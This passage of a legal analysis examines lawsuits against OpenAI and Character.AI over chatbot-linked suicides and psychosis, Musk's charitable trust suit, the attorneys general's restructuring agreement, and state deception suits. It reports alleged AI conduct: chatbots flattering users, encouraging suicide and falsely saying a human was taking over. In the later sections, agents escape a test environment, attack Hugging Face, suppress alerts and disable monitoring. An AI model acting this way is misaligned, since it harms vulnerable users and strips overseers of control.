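Much of the argument in the San Francisco proceeding repeats the argument in a Florida case. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot that played a fictional character. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let nearly all of Garcia's claims continue, including those for strict liability and negligence.

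Two parts of the ruling bear on the suits against OpenAI. Character.AI had argued that its app was a service, so product liability law did not cover it. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in it rather than from the ideas expressed in it. The company had also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

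In a statement published in the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, Garcia's lawyer, Meetali Jain, who now represents many of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI, called the ruling historic and said it set a new precedent. But Conway was a trial judge applying Florida law, so other courts, including California's, don't have to follow her ruling. She also had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, because she was deciding whether the case could continue.

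In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants take the legal questions to an appeals court early. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement ended the case before a jury heard it or an appeals court reviewed the ruling, so the same questions remain open for Schulman.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service

In its filings in the coordinated proceeding, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service". If Schulman agrees, the plaintiffs could lose their strict liability claims. They would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and could no longer use the risk-benefit test. According to George Mason University slides on chatbot liability (2026), some would call product liability law "highly punitive", which helps explain why companies resist having their chatbots classed as products.

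An older case shows why the answer is uncertain. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on a book to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. A federal appeals court in California held that the book's ideas were not a product for strict liability purposes. But it compared aeronautical charts to a compass, which people use as a tool rather than read for its ideas, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too. ChatGPT resembles both the book and the tools because it is software whose output is text.

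The families reply that they object to design choices. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, told reporters that these were "deliberate design decisions" to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The families' argument is close to the distinction Conway drew between an app's defects and its ideas.

California courts have divided over the same point in suits against social media companies. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a state judge dismissed a negligent design claim, reasoning that Facebook was more like a service than a product. A federal judge that year asked whether each disputed feature was a product, rather than classifying whole platforms.

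The second approach would help the ChatGPT plaintiffs, but more with some allegations than with others. Saved memory is plainly a software feature. Flattery is harder to separate from the ideas in the replies because it consists entirely of words. The messages telling Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over are also words, but they describe what the software can do, so a court could treat them as a malfunction.

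In *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), also in National Law Review, a lawyer predicts that the point will be "dispositive" if a court accepts OpenAI's description. That is an overstatement, because the judge running California's coordinated social media cases threw out the product liability claims in 2023 but kept the negligence claim, and *KGM v. Meta* still reached a jury. The ChatGPT plaintiffs have all pleaded negligence too. They would be better off framing it as a general failure to take care, because a claim for negligent product design could meet the same objection as in *Jacobs*.

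### Section 230

Section 230 protects companies from liability for material that other people supply, but not for material they are even partly responsible for creating. The Garcia ruling is no guide on this defence because Character.AI had not relied on it, but OpenAI raised it in its answer to the Raines' complaint.

The plaintiffs can reply that nobody else wrote ChatGPT's messages. Someone injured by a Facebook post could sue the person who wrote it, but Zane Shamblin was the only person in his last conversation with ChatGPT. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that the statute does not protect software that generates new content. His remark was not a ruling, but it fits the wording of the law. OpenAI could respond that ChatGPT learned from other people's writing and answers users' own prompts. That argument might work where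 ChatGPT repeats a passage from a website, but it poorly describes praise composed for one man about his relations with his father.

The plaintiffs can also argue that they are suing over design, not publication. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after three young men died in a high-speed crash. The court reasoned that a company's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from its role as a publisher. A Section 230 defence is "highly unlikely" to succeed, according to the National Law Review article that predicted a "dispositive" ruling on the product question. It looks like the weakest of the defences common to these suits.

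### The First Amendment

The free speech defence is more serious. When the Raines sued, *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (Daily Journal, 2025) quoted legal experts as saying that the case could depend on it. The November petitioners also expected OpenAI to use it to challenge every complaint.

Each side's position on Section 230 could weaken its position on speech. When the plaintiffs stress that OpenAI's system composed the messages, they make those messages look more like OpenAI's own expression. OpenAI would be describing the same messages as other people's information for its Section 230 defence and as protected speech for its other defence. It could avoid some of this difficulty as Character.AI did, by relying on its users' right to receive speech, which does not depend on who wrote it.

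Conway's answer was provisional. Character.AI had compared its chatbot with films and video games, which the First Amendment protects, but she wanted to know why words strung together by a language model count as speech. A later court with fuller evidence could find that they do. OpenAI's Model Spec might help the company argue this, because it shows that people there decided what ChatGPT should and should not express. The Raines rely on the same document to prove that the design was deliberate.

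If the replies are speech, the claims based on California's ban on aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide are the most vulnerable to a First Amendment defense. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's Supreme Court reviewed a similar law in the case of a former nurse who had urged strangers online to kill themselves. It struck down the bans on advising and encouraging as too broad, but upheld the ban on assisting. California's courts need not follow that decision. If they did, plaintiffs who accuse ChatGPT of giving practical help would have a stronger claim than the Shamblins, whose evidence is mainly of encouragement.

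The plaintiffs' best reply is that many of the changes they want would not suppress any idea. Age checks and a working transfer to a human do not favour one opinion over another. A demand that ChatGPT stop agreeing with people about their lives would be harder to defend on that ground.

### Causation

OpenAI argues in the Raine case that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. That argument depends on facts particular to him, but two questions of causation arise in nearly every suit.

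One question is whether a design choice produced the replies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, wrote in April 2025 that when a generative system does something, its makers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why. National Law Review uses this to suggest that the usual design-defect analysis may not fit a language model, since nobody programmed any particular sentence.

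That would make it hard to trace one message to one line of code, but the plaintiffs do not need to. They could give two versions of a model the same long conversation and compare the replies. OpenAI says its October 2025 update made unsatisfactory answers in mental health conversations much rarer, so design evidently affects how often they occur. The opacity could also count against OpenAI, because the risk-benefit test requires it to show that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers, and a company that cannot explain its product's behaviour may struggle to do that.

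The other question is whether chatbot replies can cause psychosis or suicide at all. "AI-related delusional disorder", the petitioners' term, is not an established psychiatric diagnosis. California judges can exclude speculative expert opinions under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), and the petitioners themselves called such challenges to expert testimony "virtually inevitable". Because the cases are coordinated, one ruling against the plaintiffs' psychiatric experts could damage dozens of them at once.

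Even if the plaintiffs win on that point, each must still show that ChatGPT harmed a particular person. Garcia offers little guidance on this because the case settled before the plaintiff had to prove that the chatbot caused her son's death.

### The suits filed after February 2026

The later suits cover a wider range of harm. Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued on 6 May over several months of psychological harm in 2025. He alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide that year, according to Tech Observer. If the notifications exist, they would be evidence of what OpenAI actually knew, which most of the earlier complaints lack. In June, *OpenAI sued over chatbot's alleged role in young woman's suicide* (Daily Journal, 2026) reported a suit over the death of a 24-year-old who had used GPT-4o. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide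 attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking.

In a suit from October, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to come off her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Their complaint is about dangerous medical advice and has little to do with flattery or dependence, so the five-feature design theory of November 2025 would not help them much.

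*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four more plaintiffs who sued in San Francisco on 14 October: James Gates, Mariah Hill, Garrett Works and the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. Hill and Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which both are recovering.

Habib's case could matter most to the other cases. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family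 or emotional cause for his death.

Habib died two months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model blamed in the first eight suits. His family will therefore have to show that a later model was also dangerous, even with OpenAI's newer safeguards. If they can, OpenAI will find it harder to present the earlier deaths as the result of a problem it has since fixed. Habib also died five months after Altman signed the tax return that omitted "safely", so his suit, unlike the first eight, concerns events that came after the new wording. Nothing suggests, however, that he or his family had read either version.

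Other suits, including the one brought by Soelberg's estate, remain outside the proceeding because the plaintiffs chose federal court. In April, Michigan Public (2026) reported seven more of these federal suits, over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The woman who accuses ChatGPT of helping her former boyfriend stalk her sued in San Francisco's state court, but asked another judge, Harold Kahn, for urgent protection. Within days of her filing, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that he had ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May. Kahn was responding to an immediate danger and did not have to decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

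The coordinated proceeding grew from 12 suits in February to 19 around the time Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' leaders. By 1 December it had 33, including Habib's, according to a local report, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Focal News still described ChatGPT's status as a product or a service as a central legal question, which suggests that Schulman had yet to settle it.

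## Enforcing the mission itself: Musk's suit and the agreement with two attorneys general

The families suing over ChatGPT use OpenAI's mission as background but base their claims on other law. Elon Musk, by contrast, sued to make OpenAI keep to its founding purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pursued a similar aim by negotiation. They agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 only after the company accepted a list of conditions.

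### What Musk said OpenAI had promised

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. He gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He first sued in early 2024 and took the case to federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

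In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that OpenAI's founders had agreed that the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would "seek to open source" it, and that nobody would run the organisation for private gain. They had also agreed, she wrote, that "safety should be a first-class requirement".

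Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust, and he did not sue over the promise about safety. He had to show that he had given money for a specific purpose, because a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust. He testified that he had donated on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI answered that he had attached no terms and had supported its general purposes, in line with its charter and mission. The mission's breadth therefore helped the defence, because a donor who gives to so broad a purpose has nothing specific to enforce.

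The evidence on those terms was mixed. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that in March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, because whether a charitable trust existed was "a toss-up". By January 2026 she had seen enough evidence to order a trial. Brockman had assured Musk in 2017 that he wanted to keep the nonprofit, and that November he wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a business with a stated social purpose.) Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment.

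The word "safely" had no bearing on the claims. OpenAI added it to its tax filings for 2022, two years after Musk's last payment, and removed it 15 months after he filed the federal suit. The other phrase OpenAI deleted, about financial return, did come up. Microsoft had copied it into a slide deck in August 2016, and Gonzalez Rogers cited the deck among the evidence that Microsoft knew of OpenAI's nonprofit mission. That is a more limited use of the mission than treating it as a promise.

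### How the trial ended

Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before the trial opened in Oakland, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

Safety came up in the testimony mainly through Musk's argument about money. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the path to safety is for the builders of AGI to be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". On that view, the deleted phrase about financial return was itself a safety commitment, and its removal matters at least as much as the removal of "safely".

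Gonzalez Rogers limited how far this argument could go. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, raised the danger of human extinction, she replied, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that she also thought it ironic for Musk to raise such risks while running a company in the same field. Molo's case was mostly about property, and he compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

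On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains the dispute over dates. The trust claim had a three-year time limit, and Musk filed in August 2024, so he could not win if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk also wrote publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which is hard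 to reconcile with his claim that he found out in 2023.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). No court has therefore decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI breached it.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His chances look poor, because an appeals court overturns a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for the verdict that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026. Even if Musk won, the revived case would concern OpenAI's nonprofit status, not the safety of its products.

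### How the attorneys general define the mission

The attorneys general connected the mission to ChatGPT's users much more directly. On 5 September 2025, ten days after the Raines sued, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware warned OpenAI's board that the recent deaths were "unacceptable". They wrote that ensuring AI's safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce this, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

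The agreement OpenAI signed seven weeks later is less explicit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, requires OpenAI Group's mission to be "identical" to the Foundation's, which is the one "currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation", but does not quote the certificate.

Delaware's statement, published the next day, does include safety in its description of the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology", and also calls it a "public safety mission".

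That is useful evidence of how one regulator understands the mission, but weaker evidence of its legal wording. Jennings's office dates this mission to OpenAI's incorporation in 2015, but the founding purpose quoted in Gonzalez Rogers's order was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence".

The agreement does not cover the tax return. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the mission in OpenAI Group's corporate charter, but it can reword the mission on its Form 990 without telling him. Ebrahim's question about whether Bonta knew of the deletion therefore matters little. Altman signed the return with the shortened mission three weeks after the memorandum, and Bonta had relied on the certificate, not the return.

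### The safety terms

The strongest safety power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings but cannot sit on that board.

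Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee's requests for more information had also held up other releases, and reports that he described no resistance from the company. So the committee has used its power, though OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or why.

According to the memorandum, the committee's authority comes from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. The resolution was in force when OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025 and expanded ChatGPT's memory in April. Nothing public shows whether the committee looked at either change.

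The agreement also requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding "safety and security issues". They may weigh profit on other issues.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue, which the memorandum does not define. A decision to release a model that could help someone build a weapon surely qualifies. But the families' suits concern how much a chatbot flatters people, what it remembers about them and whether it keeps a conversation going, which OpenAI could treat as ordinary product decisions. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that the company has not published its own interpretation.

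OpenAI also made a promise closer to the subject of the suits, agreeing to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" from its AI. But the promise sets no standard or deadline, and the word "continue" suggests that OpenAI could meet it by carrying on as before. Not For Private Gain rated the company "partially compliant", citing both its new protections for minors and the litigation and expert criticism over whether those protections are adequate.

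### Ebrahim's argument about accountability

The committee's powers partly answer Ebrahim's complaint that neither board's mission mentions safety. They come from a board resolution and a contract, so they do not depend on the mission's wording. OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter and follow its principles in pursuing the mission. The Charter makes specific safety commitments, including a promise that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it.

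His point is stronger against the rule on what directors may consider, which excludes profit but leaves them only "benefits all of humanity" as a goal. A director could approve a chatbot that harms a small number of users on the grounds that it helps hundreds of millions of others. Under the older wording, the director would also have had to explain how the chatbot benefited people safely. Bonta and Jennings evidently think the short mission already requires safe deployment, but its wording would support a director who disagreed.

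Ebrahim's other objection is that the overlap between the two boards makes the arrangement circular, because the directors in effect supervise themselves.

The agreement only partly solves this problem. It required OpenAI to have, within a year of the restructuring, one director besides Kolter who served only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, with about a month left, OpenAI had not named one, and the two directors it had added in July sat on both boards. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on where their loyalties lie, but OpenAI Group's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation had assigned any staff to oversee the company.

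Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave testimony at Musk's trial that supports Ebrahim's concern. He described OpenAI Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters reporters asked how it would keep the Foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about the two delays is some evidence against this.

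A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier but advised that the test did not need to stop. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about this. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety. It inferred this from the bad outcome, since the directors' deliberations are not public. The rating also comes from opponents of the restructuring, though their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final deal "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal.

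Ebrahim is probably right that the boards are hard to hold to account, but the overlapping membership and the secrecy look like bigger reasons than the removal of "safely". Restoring the word would not reveal which models the committee delayed or give it any staff.

### The Foundation's shares and its control of the board

Some critics of the restructuring confuse ownership with control. Ebrahim concludes from the Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI Group that it gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. Gioino likewise writes that it "ceded 74% control".

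The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake that could be outvoted every time in an ordinary company, but it also holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Microsoft's 27% stake does not carry that power. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission.

This control has limits. The memorandum gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint directors but doesn't describe its power to remove them that way, so other shareholders may also be able to remove them. The Foundation's board can decide to give up its Class N shares. Bonta would get 21 days' notice of a change of control, but the memorandum gives him no veto.

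The Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI Group is also most of its wealth, so if its committee delays a profitable model, the charity may have less to give away. Ebrahim prefers the example of Health Net, a California health insurer that became a for-profit company in 1992. Regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a separate nonprofit foundation, which gave the foundation majority control. That foundation's wealth would still have depended on the company, but investors would have found it much harder to outvote the foundation.

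### Who can go to court

California once let only its attorney general sue to enforce a charity's purpose. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's Supreme Court extended the right to trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest". In a 2005 case over a professorship at UCLA, an appeals court let a donor sue because the university had not used the gift as agreed. Gonzalez Rogers relied on both decisions when she ruled that Musk could sue. She also relied on a newer summary of trust law that lists donors among those who can sue, though OpenAI had argued that California's courts had never adopted that part.

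An injured user does not ordinarily fit any of these categories. The court in *Holt* wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public. Jennings's office describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity as "all of humanity" and the attorney general as their representative. Adam Raine was a beneficiary in that sense, but he had no special interest on that basis because everyone else is a beneficiary too.

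The same problem affects OpenAI's agreement in the memorandum that the Foundation's directors owe duties to its "public beneficiaries". This resembles the "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity that the Raines quote in their complaint, but the memorandum makes the directors' duties subject to Delaware law, under which the attorney general represents those beneficiaries. The usual remedies for a breach of charitable trust would not suit the families either. A court can order the return of misused assets or remove the people responsible, but these remedies do not compensate parents for a death.

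The right to enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose is even narrower. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. Under Delaware's corporation law, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over how the directors strike that balance. In early 2026, when OpenAI Group was worth more than $500 billion, a 2% stake was worth over $10 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft own enough to sue, but the Foundation would be suing directors it had appointed, most of whom also sit on the Foundation's board.

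A stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner, would lower the threshold to $2 million worth of shares. Pension funds and wealthy individuals could meet that threshold, but a user who owns no shares could not. Under the same law, directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because those outsiders have an interest in the company's public benefit.

The restructuring agreement is a contract between OpenAI and Bonta's office. Either party can take a dispute to San Francisco Superior Court, which is also handling the coordinated ChatGPT cases. The families in those cases are not parties to the agreement, and under one clause it does not determine either side's rights in any other litigation.

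California sometimes allows outsiders to enforce a contract meant to help them, so a parent might still argue that OpenAI made its promise about teenagers for the benefit of children like theirs. *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974) is a serious obstacle to that argument. Companies had accepted government money to create jobs in a poor part of Los Angeles, and residents sued, saying the companies had not provided them. The state's Supreme Court held that the residents could not enforce the contracts, even though the jobs were meant for people like them. The first eight ChatGPT plaintiffs face a second obstacle, because the harm in their cases came before the agreement. Mathias Habib died six months after it, so his family would face only the first obstacle.

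In practice, enforcement depends on the two attorneys general. Bonta's office can meet OpenAI Group's senior staff every quarter and require timely information about the company's operations. A private plaintiff could demand neither without suing first. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, but Bonta reserved all his rights, including the right to sue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the company had told the public about safety.

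## The suits by California and Florida: liability for what OpenAI said about safety

Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026, a little over a year after he agreed not to oppose their restructuring. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. Both officials accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety.

A deception claim avoids several of the families' difficulties. The wrong is the misleading statement, so a state can win penalties without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death or that it is a product rather than a service. Section 230 is also little help to OpenAI, because the company wrote its own announcements. But the state must identify a statement definite enough to be false.

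### What California alleges

Bonta's suit concerns the two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test, and similar incidents. It does not concern ChatGPT's effect on users' mental health. He opened an investigation in early September (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, relaying Politico) and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

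Bonta opens the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* by describing four assurances that he considers misleading. The table's allegation about monitoring comes from a later passage, which Boone (2026) summarised for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

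| OpenAI's assurance, in Bonta's paraphrase | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks, and says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed protections while training and experimenting, and broke its own internal policies |
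| It monitored its models robustly | In October it reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
| Its test environments were secure enough to contain the models | It lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

These are Bonta's paraphrases, and OpenAI's exact words will matter. "Appropriate" and "robust" are open to interpretation. "Constant oversight" is easier to check, because it depends on whether someone was watching the tests. Staff had noticed suspicious activity before the attack, so the company could argue that oversight existed but the people doing it misjudged what they saw. That would help it against the charge of deception, but it would also support Bonta's allegation that the testing was dangerous.

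Bonta also objects to what OpenAI left out. It told his investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Different definitions of an incident might explain part of the gap, but Bonta says he cannot tell because OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

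### The missing mission and the missing agreement

Those opening paragraphs set out Bonta's legal theory without mentioning OpenAI's mission or the restructuring agreement. The word "safely" appears once, where Bonta writes that AI companies, "like any business", are responsible for developing their models safely. He bases that duty on their being businesses, not on anything OpenAI promised about its purpose.

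This is a change from September 2025, when he based his warning to OpenAI on its charitable mission. The restructuring agreement also entitles him to timely information, so he could have cited it in his complaint that the company is stonewalling him.

He had practical reasons to choose another route, since the agreement has no penalties and does not define safety issues. To enforce the mission, he would have had to persuade a judge that "benefits all of humanity" requires particular precautions in a test environment. A deception claim lets him compare what OpenAI told people with what it did.

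### The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance

Bonta makes two kinds of claim. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which the families also use. It bans "fraudulent" business practices, but the word has a broader meaning there than in an ordinary fraud case. Bonta has to show that OpenAI's practices were likely to deceive members of the public. He does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive them, or that anyone relied on its statements and lost money.

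OpenAI may answer that its remarks about research were not advertising, but *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) makes that defence difficult. Nike had used press releases and letters to defend conditions in its suppliers' factories, and a Californian sued, alleging that its statements were false. The California Supreme Court let the suit continue, holding that a company's factual statements about its own operations can count as commercial speech when it makes them to promote sales, even if they do not describe the product. OpenAI's assurances about testing resemble Nike's statements about factories, although Bonta would still need to connect OpenAI's assurances with its customers.

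The second claim is for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. This claim depends on what OpenAI did, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. AI testing is a less familiar kind of nuisance, and OpenAI can point out that it has since changed its procedures.

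Bonta wants court orders that would end the alleged practices and remove the danger. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) and Xinhua report that he also asks for the return of money OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of its profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in such penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after counting violations largely by the number of misleading documents the company circulated. None of the money Bonta seeks would compensate the families who are suing over ChatGPT.

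OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Those steps are relevant to whether a judge needs to order further changes, but neither they nor the conduct of OpenAI's competitors rebuts the allegation that the company's earlier assurances were untrue.

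Four nonprofits had already made the point about competitors. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before Bonta sued, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet that law's requirement of a financial loss by spending its own resources to counter the practice it is challenging.

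### What Florida alleges

Florida's suit is much closer to the families' suits. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed in a state court in Highlands County, has ten counts. Four are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others are for negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Altman is a defendant on every count except fraudulent misrepresentation.

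Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, helped people plan violence, made teenagers dependent on it and weakened its users' ability to think. He also accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. His Florida examples include the Florida State University shooting and the deaths of two University of South Florida students in 2026.

Much of Uthmeier's account of individual users is second-hand. He takes the stories of Adam Raine and Joshua Enneking largely from their families' complaints, and Allan Brooks's from a magazine article. His lawyers do not mention that Enneking lived in Florida, which would make his death especially relevant. They write that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of "their communications", but that figure is Steven Adler's and came from a single conversation. Florida will need the chats or witnesses to prove these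 accounts at trial.

The deception count rests on four groups of statements and an omission. According to Uthmeier, OpenAI falsely represented that:

- ChatGPT is safe to use, partly by describing safety as a core part of its mission;
- ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks reliably;
- ChatGPT has human characteristics, through its use of "I" and emotional language;
- it tests ChatGPT's safety adequately.

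The omission is a failure to warn of ChatGPT's dangers. To support the second item, his lawyers quote Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and cite advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a farm and a tamale business.

The first item matters most here because Florida makes a statement about OpenAI's mission part of the alleged wrong, while the Raines, the Shamblins and Brooks mention the mission only as background. Florida's lawyers take the statement from a page on OpenAI's website that gives the mission in its short form. OpenAI then defines safety as "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones" and calls it "core to our mission".

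The suits do not mention the tax returns or the removal of "safely", which had been in the news for more than three months. Neither was needed, because OpenAI's own page connected safety with the shorter mission. The suits quote the other phrase OpenAI later deleted, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", from its founding announcement in 2015. According to the suits, that promise lasted until the for-profit arm opened in March 2019. But OpenAI kept the phrase in its tax filings through the return for 2023, so the suits leave out several later repetitions of the promise.

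### Proving that safety was not "core"

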